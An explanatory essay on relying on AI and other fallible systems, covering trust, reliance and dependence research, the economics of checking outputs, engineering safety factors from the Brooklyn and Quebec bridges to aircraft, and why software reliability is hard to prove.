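# Relying on AI and on other fallible systems: trust, dependence and safety margins

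## What trust, reliance, dependence and safety margins mean

People rely every day on systems that sometimes fail. Autopilots disconnect, satellite signals drop out, courts convict innocent people and doctors miss tumours. Societies carry on because they have developed habits and reserves to deal with such failures. Artificial intelligence (AI) also fails sometimes, and relying on it poses an old problem in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. An operator has to decide when to let a machine act and when to step in, usually without fully understanding how it works. In *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review, Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers both autopilots and chatbots.

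### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will serve one's goals when one is uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on what the system says or does. Dependence is how much one would lose, and for how long, if the system became unavailable.

A woman's only way to get to work is a bus that fails to turn up one morning in ten. She does not trust the bus, but she relies on it anyway, and she depends on it because she would lose her job without it. If she buys a bicycle, she will depend on the bus less, even though she trusts it no more than before and may still ride it most days. Her neighbour trusts the lift in their building completely but does not rely on it, preferring to take the stairs for exercise.

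Many people seem to rely on AI without trusting it much, as the woman does with the bus. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 US adults, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, a share that had hardly changed. AP-NORC (2026) found that confidence in the accuracy of AI answers had risen somewhat since 2024, but 49% of adults still had little or none. Using AI doesn't always mean relying on it, since a person can check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. But some users have little choice about using it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from the summer of 2026, 31% of employed adults said that their job requires AI.

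Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's attitude towards automation (trust) and their behaviour (reliance, which the paper calls "dependence"). People who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more, and when experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found another way in which trust and reliance can differ. They asked online workers to judge whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, a 51-to-49 split. Each person answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then switch. For half of the 80 people in the analysis, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials; for the rest, it fell from 100% to 50%. The first group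 gradually switched to the aid's answer more often and the second group less often, while stated trust showed no detectable change in either. The effect was weak. The two trends differed from each other, but neither differed significantly from zero by itself, and participants had little at stake in a colour-guessing game. Still, both pieces of work are evidence against using a trust questionnaire to predict what people will do.

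Hard tasks help to explain the gap between trust and reliance. As a task gets harder, an aid makes more mistakes, and the ones people notice lower their trust in it. But people also find the task harder, so they may rely on the aid more, sometimes when they would have done better alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people follow automated advice, repeats an earlier comparison of such an aid to a "concrete life preserver".

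Dependence needs the most care of the three terms, because people often use it to mean heavy use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, does not count very long conversations, or use across many parts of life, as dependency by themselves, so long as the person still functions independently and has other resources. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), on software engineers, likewise treats dependence as a practical adaptation that may or may not cause trouble. Self-reports are harder to interpret. In a May 2026 poll by Rainie and Anderson, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), 39% of chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers. This shows that they worry about a habit, but not how they would manage without the chatbot, which someone would have to take away to find out.

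People can become dependent on a machine without choosing to, because they stop practising a task it does for them and lose the skill. This is called deskilling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish single misjudgements from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting a machine's processes for one's own judgement. They concede that people have lost some skill at mental arithmetic by using calculators, but say this hardly matters because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They argue that language models could weaken reasoning and writing in general while still making errors. Better models will make fewer errors, but they could still weaken these skills, and their users will probably practise even less.

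### What trust rests on and how well it fits

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They chose "attitude" deliberately, following a chain from psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to become vulnerable, or as the act of relying. A pilot may trust the autopilot and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it. If trust meant the act of relying, a researcher could not distinguish that pilot from one who left the autopilot off out of distrust.

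Trust in this sense has three bases. Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A driver might trust a navigation app because it has found the way fifty times (performance), because she knows that it searches an up-to-date map for the fastest route (process), or because she believes that its makers want to get her home rather than send her past their advertisers' shops (purpose). Purpose is harder to apply to machines, because between people it covers loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so trusting a machine's purpose means trusting the people who made it.

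Trust with a single basis tends to be brittle, and it also matters which basis comes first. Trust between people usually starts with performance and develops into something like faith only late. With machines the order can reverse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. A newcomer to a chatbot who has seen the advertisements but not the error record is in much the same position.

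How well does trust match the system? Lee and See give three measures:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's real capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If one tool is right 60% of the time and another 99%, and a user trusts both about equally, her resolution is poor.
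- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. Functional specificity means trusting one function and not another; temporal specificity means adjusting as conditions change, for instance when fog blinds a camera.

Calibration has a second meaning, which applies to the source of the advice. A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain.

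People can calibrate their trust well without being suspicious by temperament. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the comparison group caught 18.7%.

Programmers' use of AI is a current example of something like functional specificity. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), those who develop with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. They may think AI is worse at that work, or they may think it equally good but hold back because mistakes there are more serious. The second reason would be a judgement about stakes rather than trust.

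### Misuse and disuse

Trusting a system too much or too little does damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names still used today. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest.

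False alarms are a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can give mostly false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 readings shows a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of healthy readings. In 1,000 readings, it will sound about ten times for nothing and once for a real fault, so an operator who learns to ignore it will usually be right. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

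Recent writers mostly prefer the terms overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting right output. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. People also rely more on output when checking it takes more effort, according to earlier research described in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026).

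Appropriate reliance means relying on a system when it is reliable enough, given the harm its errors could do, and not relying on it otherwise. Laboratory studies score this case by case against a known right answer. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that such measures depend on an answer nobody has at the moment of decision, and that anyone who had it would not need the AI. Judging reliance in hindsight can also be unfair. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a system that errs once in 100,000 cases may still have followed a sensible policy. Users need a way to choose that policy beforehand.

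### When checking an output pays

Suppose that a firm uses an AI system to draft contracts, and that an employee can review each draft before it goes out. Four quantities settle whether the review is worth it:

- p, the chance that a draft contains an error;
- d, the share of errors that a check catches;
- L, the loss from an uncaught error;
- C, the cost of checking one draft.

If a draft has probability p of containing an error that would cost the firm L, the expected loss without a check is pL. A check costs C and catches an error with probability d, so the expected cost with a check is C + p(1 − d)L. Checking is therefore cheaper when pdL, the expected loss it prevents, is greater than C.

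Let a check catch 80% of errors and cost $40, and let an uncaught error cost $5,000.

| Chance of error (p) | Expected cost per draft without checking | Expected cost per draft with checking | Value of the check (p × d × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $40 + $20 = $60 | $80 | Check |
| 1% | $50 | $40 + $10 = $50 | $40 | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $25 | $40 + $5 = $45 | $20 | Do not check |

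The system at 0.5% still makes mistakes, but on these figures, not checking for them is the right choice. The calculation assumes that corrections are free and that a reviewer never spoils a good draft.

People often forget d, the chance that the check catches an error. A reviewer who has read 200 clean drafts in a row may skim the next one. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as a result, a check at p = 2% is worth only $30, which is less than it costs. In that case, improving the check makes more sense than dropping it.

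Factories have worked with a similar rule for decades. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the statistician W. E. Deming attacked inspecting a sample from each shipment in a 1986 book and proposed a threshold for choosing between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. With a perfect check (d = 1), the rule above takes the same form, with every item inspected if p exceeds C/L and none otherwise. A year before the book, Papadakis had tried Deming's criterion on manufacturing examples and found that full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. In several of the examples, the factory never improved its process enough to stop inspecting. The criterion also rests on the critical assumption that someone monitors the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. An AI system that changes with each update may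 not meet that condition.

### Where the rule breaks down

Often nobody knows p. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are unknown but can be found out, and from uncertainty, where they cannot. A firm facing ambiguity can estimate p by checking for a while and counting the errors. Because the check in the example misses a fifth of errors, the firm would need about 375 checks in a row without catching an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 1% break-even point. Those checks would cost $15,000. If the firm then stops checking entirely, it will not notice if the rate rises again.

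Uncertainty is worse than a risk with a known probability p, because it includes failures that no value of p can describe. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths is shorter as a storm comes in. The tool correctly picks the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The advice was accurate, but the decision went badly because the length of the path wasn't the only thing that mattered.

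The rule also assumes that losses average out, but an irreversible loss may not. Suppose an error would cost $10 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The $40 check is then worth only $8, so the rule favors skipping it. But a firm that makes 10,000 such decisions a year and could not survive the loss faces about a 1% chance of ruin every year. Its owners might reasonably pay for the checks, since money saved by skipping them can't make up for losing the firm. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps rather than only answering, raise this problem directly because they can send a payment or delete a file before anyone has looked.

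Finally, errors may come in clusters. At p = 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 drafts contains five bad ones on average, which cost the firm $25,000. Suppose instead that 199 batches in 200 are perfect and a faulty template ruins all 1,000 drafts in the other. The average is the same, but the firm loses $5 million at once. Applied to each draft separately, the rule is still not to check. But reading five drafts from each batch, at $200 per batch, would expose the bad batch more than 99.9% of the time. Deming disliked sampling for a steady process, but it is needed when errors cluster like this.

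### Margins, redundancy and fallbacks

Checking protects only against errors that somebody catches. Other protections work even when nobody notices anything wrong.

A safety margin is a reserve, such as strength, time, money or capacity, between normal operation and failure. An hour's extra fuel is a margin, and so is a week between drafting a contract and signing it. A safety factor expresses a margin as a ratio. A beam that can bear 30 tonnes has a safety factor of 2 if engineers expect it to carry at most 15.

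Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. If two pumps each fail on one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day once in a million days.

A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. If both pumps draw power from a cable that fails one day in 10,000, the cable is a hundred times more likely to stop them both than separate failures on the same day, and a third pump on the same cable would hardly help. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same concern about hospitals and other critical services that buy the same AI system, since a flaw in it would affect all of them. A second medical opinion is also worth less than it seems if both doctors consulted the same model.

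A fallback, like the bicycle, is another way to keep a service going, perhaps at a lower level, when the usual one is unavailable. Fallbacks lower dependence on the main system without making it more reliable, but they need upkeep. For example, a paper map doesn't help a driver who has forgotten how to read one.

Judging whether people rely too much on a bridge, an autopilot or an AI model requires asking how often it fails, what evidence supports that failure rate, how people decide when to rely on it, what safety margin protects them, and what happens when it fails or is unavailable.

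## Bridges and airframes: how safety factors are set

Before structural engineers design a part, they choose its minimum safety factor. This is the load at which the part would fail divided by the largest load they expect. People probably built things stronger than necessary long before anyone calculated safety factors. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) dates numerical safety factors to the later nineteenth century. The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the term to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

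Hansson summarises the standard account, in which the extra strength compensates for five things: loads heavier than foreseen, material worse than expected, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Human error includes bad workmanship, and rust or fatigue makes the material worse over time. Engineers can often measure how much loads and materials vary, but they can't measure in advance how wrong their theory is.

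The same safety factor has to cover all these problems. Suppose a rod has to carry 10 tonnes and an engineer designs it to bear 30. The steel turns out 10% weaker than specified, rust removes a fifth of the remaining strength, and the actual load is 15 tonnes. The rod can now bear 21.6 tonnes, so its safety factor has fallen from 3 to 1.44, but it holds. If the engineer's formula had also overstated the rod's strength, and the true strength were a third lower, the rod would bear only 14.4 tonnes and would break.

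### Brooklyn and Quebec

The builders of the Brooklyn Bridge in New York gave its cables a safety factor of six. The specification called for steel wire that could withstand 3,400 pounds of tension, and the project needed 6.8 million pounds of it, according to Modern Steel Construction (2011). J. Lloyd Haigh won the contract, but the chief engineer, Washington Roebling, distrusted him enough to have every ring of wire checked at the factory. According to *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016), Haigh evaded the checks by replacing accepted wire with rejected wire, either overnight or by diverting the wagons on their way to the bridge. The inspectors noticed that the pile of rejected wire was not growing.

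By the time Roebling reported the fraud in July 1878, the cables contained as much as 221 tons of bad wire that nobody could remove. He estimated that the cables still had a safety factor of five. Wire Rope News' *Brooklyn Bridge* quotes his view that this was perfectly safe, "provided nothing further takes place". He also made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable, about 3% more, at no charge. The weak wire is still in the cables (The Daily Beast, *Corruption Was Built Into the Brooklyn Bridge*).

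A rough calculation supports Roebling. The bad wire made up 6.5% of the total. If it had no strength and Haigh's men had spread it evenly over the four cables, the safety factor would have fallen from 6 to about 5.6. If all of it had gone into one cable, that cable would still have had a factor of about 4.4.

The Quebec Bridge had a much smaller safety margin. It was a cantilever bridge, in which two arms extend from piers and support a span between them. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which made it the longest of its kind in the world. He also allowed stresses of 21,000 to 24,000 pounds per square inch in the steel, when the usual value was 16,000, according to Griggs in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. For the same steel, the higher allowed stress alone reduced the safety factor by a quarter to a third.

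Peter Szlapka, who designed the bridge, did not increase his estimate of its dead load, the weight of the structure itself, when the span grew. In April 1904 he put it at about 62.7 million pounds, but the final figure from the drawings was 73.3 million, 17% more. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that by early 1905 the engineers could have computed the weight of the arm then being drawn to within about 2%, but nobody did. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when part of the bridge was already standing. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, judged them still safe, and let the work go on.

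In August 1907, plates began to bend in one of the lower chords, the long members that carry compression along the bottom of the bridge. Norman McLure, Cooper's man on the site, measured a bulge that grew from ¾ inch to 2¼ inches in just over a week. Other engineers insisted that the plates had been bent from the start. On 29 August McLure took his worries to Cooper in New York, who had him telegraph the builders to stop work. The bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 men. Only 11 of the workers on the span survived, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006).

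The extra weight hastened the collapse, but the Royal Commission mainly blamed the design of the lower chords, which failed under the ordinary stresses of construction, before the bridge had carried any trains. The commission added that the weight error would have been enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

Roebling and Cooper made much the same decision. Each discovered an error too late to undo it, estimated how much of the margin it had used up, and carried on. Roebling could estimate what was left because his inspectors had tested the wire and he knew roughly how much bad wire had got past them. Cooper was subtracting 7 to 10% from a margin that nobody had measured, since the designers had not made the special tests that columns of this size required. The commission thought that engineers could build a safe bridge of that span, but only with considerably more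 metal than they would need if they understood such columns better.

### Why aircraft make do with 1.5

Wilbur Wright told his father in 1900 that he was building his flying machine to sustain about five times his own weight. Airliners today have a safety factor of 1.5. US regulations multiply the limit load, the largest load that designers expect in service, by this factor to get the ultimate load.

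The safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft came from flight experience. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history of US Air Force practice, describe how engineers in the 1920s assumed a factor of about 2, with no firm limit on how pilots flew. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled out of a dive at 7.8 times the force of gravity (7.8 g) in an aircraft designed for 8.5 g, which left a factor of less than 1.1. A later fighter designed for 12 g reached 9 g. Aircraft were regularly flying at two-thirds of their design load or more and returning undamaged. The US Army Air Corps therefore adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and required it generally in 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification of 1936, later said that the figure was an opinion about what service flying was like.

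When the safety factor of 1.5 was set, the aluminium alloy that designers were using broke at 1.7 times the stress that permanently deformed it. A popular story that the factor came from this ratio relies on a different alloy, which had a ratio of about 1.5 but was only just coming into use.

Manufacturers verify the safety factor by testing as well as by calculation. Engineers load a full-size structure to the limit load and check that it recovers without harmful permanent deformation. They then raise the load to 1.5 times the limit and check that the structure doesn't break. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen object to spacecraft designers' habit of skipping the test when the calculated factor is at least 2. They argue that a high factor doesn't help if the designer has misunderstood how the load travels through the structure.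 The Quebec Bridge is a good example.

Zipay and colleagues also take a narrower view than Hansson of what the factor is for. They want it to cover loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it is not meant to cover errors of analysis, poor design, variable materials or misdrilled holes. By contrast, Epstein recalled that in 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor, but took no action after hearing that it also allowed for inaccurate stress analysis, among other things. Zipay and colleagues accept that spare strength helps whatever the cause of the trouble, but they call this luck. Their advice not to count on it is sensible, because an aircraft weakened by sloppy work may also meet a storm and need the same spare strength.

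This narrower job is one reason why aircraft can have smaller safety factors than bridges. Aircraft makers allow for weak metal by using strength values with a known statistical basis, and they control bad workmanship through quality checks. If an aircraft may have exceeded its limit load, mechanics inspect it before it flies again. Designers also know the loads better, because they have measured them in flight and can restrict pilots' speeds and manoeuvres. Bridge engineers have had less to learn from. They rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, according to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, and since most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown.

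Weight is the other reason. Zipay and colleagues give a formula, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of that weight. Raising it from 1.5 to 6, the Brooklyn Bridge's factor, would multiply the weight by about 2.3, although 6 is far outside the range of the data behind the formula. NASA uses 1.4 for spacecraft but compensates with other precautions, such as updating the flight software on launch day to control the loads during ascent.

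Aircraft sometimes meet more than their limit load. In 1979 a Boeing 727 dived 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, suffered substantial structural damage, and landed with all 89 people alive. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence that far exceeded its design limit. Loads can also change because people use an aircraft differently. AFGROW, a US source on cracks in aircraft structures, describes how crews of the B-47 bomber began training below 1,000 feet, where turbulence is worse. The designers' estimate of the loads no longer applied, even though the aircraft was as strong as before.

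### Two designs with the same factor

A safety factor compares two numbers, but strength and load both vary. Failures happen where the two ranges overlap, when an unusually weak part meets an unusually heavy load. Engineers measure the distance from failure with the reliability index, β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The numerator is the average margin, meaning strength minus load. The denominator is the standard deviation of that margin, because the variances of strength and load add when the two are independent. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point of failure.

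Two designs each have a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 1.5. In the first, the standard deviation is 15 for strength and 20 for load. Strength minus load then averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(225 + 400) = 25, so β is 50/25 = 2. In the second, better steel and better-known loads halve both standard deviations, and β rises to 4.

| | Looser design | Tighter design |
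|---|---|---|
| Safety factor (ratio of means) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviations of strength and load | 15 and 20 | 7.5 and 10 |
| β | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of failure, normal curves | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Chance of failure, lognormal curves | 2.9% | 0.012% |

If strength and load follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the first design is about 700 times as likely to fail as the second, though both have the same safety factor. This is a strong reason to calculate the probability of failure.

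The last row of the table shows why these failure probabilities should be treated with care. It keeps the same means and standard deviations but uses lognormal curves, which are slightly lopsided. The change hardly matters for the looser design but makes failure about four times as likely for the tighter one, because so small a probability depends entirely on the far ends of the curves, where there are almost no data. Hansson notes that there are often too few test results for materials to show which curve is right.

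### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Advocates of probabilistic methods can point out that a fixed factor makes some structures needlessly heavy and leaves others less safe than they look. Many building codes now compromise by replacing the single overall factor with separate partial factors for loads and strengths, which researchers can tune to reach a target reliability. Larsen and Raju propose a similar method for aerospace in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*. Engineers can save material this way. At TUM in Munich, the research project *Structural design code of the 21th century* looks for "hidden safety", the extra strength that structures have because the codes use simplified and cautious models.

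Hansson's objection rests on the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He uses "uncertainty" for everything that Benk and Sokol split into ambiguity and uncertainty. Engineers know the failure rates of some components quite well, but they have no meaningful probability for a failure that nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how a calculation could allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

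Hansson illustrates this with a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they saved, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

Uncertainty is a good reason to have a safety margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Any calculation might be wrong, so the same argument would justify a second set of lifeboats, or a safety factor of 12 for the Brooklyn Bridge. In practice, engineers have chosen the size of the margin from experience, as the Air Corps did with 1.5, but experience is less useful for a design unlike any before it.

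Blunders are a problem for both sides. Suppose that one design in 1,000 contains a mistake that gives the structure an even chance of collapsing. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the average chance of failure, about sixteen times the 0.003% that the formula gives for the tighter design. When European codes were moving to partial factors, the structural engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much attention to these factors disguises the real danger, gross error in design or construction. Somewhat larger factors would not have saved the Quebec Bridge if its chords were as weak as the commission believed. A full-scale test of a chord, or an independent engineer with the authority to stop the work, might have saved it.

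Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help them set priorities and judge how much a safety measure achieves, while safety factors deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. This seems right, and it is roughly what engineers do. *Reliability based structural design*, a review of the probabilistic approach, holds that this approach should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, but acknowledges that practitioners still use other safety concepts such as robustness. A US military bulletin on drones, *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, uses "factor of uncertainty" for what engineers used to call the factor of safety.

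### Can an AI system have a safety factor?

Engineers can set a numerical safety factor only if they can measure both the load and the strength, and if failure depends on the ratio between the two. For example, a beam that holds 30 tonnes will also hold 10, so one test at a high load covers all the lower ones.

The computers that run an AI model meet these conditions. If they can handle 30,000 requests a minute and the operator expects at most 20,000, the service has a safety factor of 1.5 against overload.

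A safety factor is harder to define for the correctness of the model's answers, because the load would have to be something like the difficulty of the task, which has no agreed unit. Task length is a partial substitute. Giving an AI agent shorter tasks than it can usually complete provides a kind of margin, though a short task can still be hard.

Strength is easier to measure, since testers can count how many questions a model gets right, but the result holds only for similar questions and the same version of the model. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) similarly requires spacecraft engineers to define the limit loads well, control how parts are made, and test hardware that is as close as practical to what will fly. The company behind a chatbot can control how it makes the model and test the version it releases, but it can't define the limit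 load, because users may ask anything. Users may also find new uses for the model after testing, as the B-47's crews did for their aircraft.

AI does worst on the last condition. A model that answers a hard question correctly may get an easier one wrong, so success at a high load doesn't guarantee success at a lower one. The lawyers who filed a brief with six invented citations had not overloaded the model in any obvious sense. Attackers make this worse because, unlike wind on a bridge, they can search for weak points, trying thousands of wordings until one makes a model misbehave.

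A safety factor like 1.5 would therefore mean little for the accuracy of AI. Testers can estimate an error rate directly, but Hansson's warning still applies, since even a good estimate may not hold in a new setting. He included unexpected failures in complex new software among the things whose probability engineers can hardly estimate adequately.

A firm can still set a safety factor for the damage an AI agent could do. Suppose the firm could survive a loss of $1 million and lets an agent make payments from an account that holds $100,000. If the agent can't borrow or reach any other money, the firm has a safety factor of 10 against ruin from those payments, however badly the agent behaves. Ten such agents running on the same model would bring the factor down to 1, because a single flaw could empty all ten accounts.

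## Airliners: automation that pilots must be ready to replace

Autopilots are almost as old as aeroplanes. In 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes kept his biplane level. A British airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965, and the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, put computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Machines also took over the work of the navigator, the radio operator and eventually the flight engineer, leaving two pilots in the cockpit. They typically steer by hand for a few minutes around take-off and landing, and supervise the automation for the rest of the flight.

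Flying is now very safe. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. There was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

Automation is not the only reason for this, because engines, airports and training also improved. Accident rates also vary widely between regions whose airlines fly many of the same aircraft. Over the past five years, jets registered in Africa had 5.37 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for jets registered in North Asia. These rates are based on only a few accidents a year, but a gap that large suggests that safety depends heavily on the people and institutions around the machine.

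### One failure in a billion hours

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show regulators what happens when each system fails. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the classes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
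| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

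The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They wanted Concorde to do better than that. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, which came to one per billion hours.

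The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If flights last two and a half hours on average, the world's airliners fly about 97 million hours a year. If every airliner had a hundred possible types of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, they would cause nearly ten disasters a year, more than the eight fatal accidents from all causes in 2025. Real aircraft evidently do better than the limit or have fewer ways to fail catastrophically. The FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

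With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so makers need redundancy. They also have to look for hidden failures, because a backup that has already failed gives no protection. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup valve has failed unnoticed, the main valve must fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both to one in a billion per hour. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA expects makers to look for fires, leaks, maintenance errors and other common causes that could disable both valves.

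### Why testing cannot show it

Engineers can test a valve until it wears out. Software doesn't wear out, but it may contain a mistake that causes a failure only with an unusual input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to show that such failures were rare enough.

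If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Flight control software may handle ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. For the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single copy of the software would then run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

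The regulators' limit is one in a billion per hour, not per ten-hour flight, so it is ten times less strict than this example. Even so, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the software meets it. All the world's airliners together would take about 31 years to fly that many hours, and a change to the software could invalidate the result.

One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli considered was to track how quickly a program becomes more reliable as programmers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. For one experimental program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

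The other shortcut was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the rate could be as high as one in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. For very reliable software, testing can't show that shared failures are rare enough, since failures too rare to observe could still be frequent enough to exceed the limit.

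Regulators judge an airliner's software mainly by how its makers develop it, a process the FAA calls development assurance. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for the software, and check that the finished code meets them. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this work, so a regulator who accepts critical software relies on the engineers' understanding of it and on how similar software has performed in service.

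Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in methods, disasters in life-critical systems would become more frequent. This has not happened with airliners, which is some evidence that rigorous development works. But rigorous development shows only that software meets its requirements, and the requirements themselves may be dangerous, as they were on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Pilots as the backup

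The maker of an aircraft system may count on pilots as a backup who will notice a failure and respond to it. Engineers must justify a failure rate for a part such as a valve, but the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. Instead, if specialists agree that pilots will recognise the problem and that the response won't overload them, the safety analysis may assume that the crew responds successfully every time.

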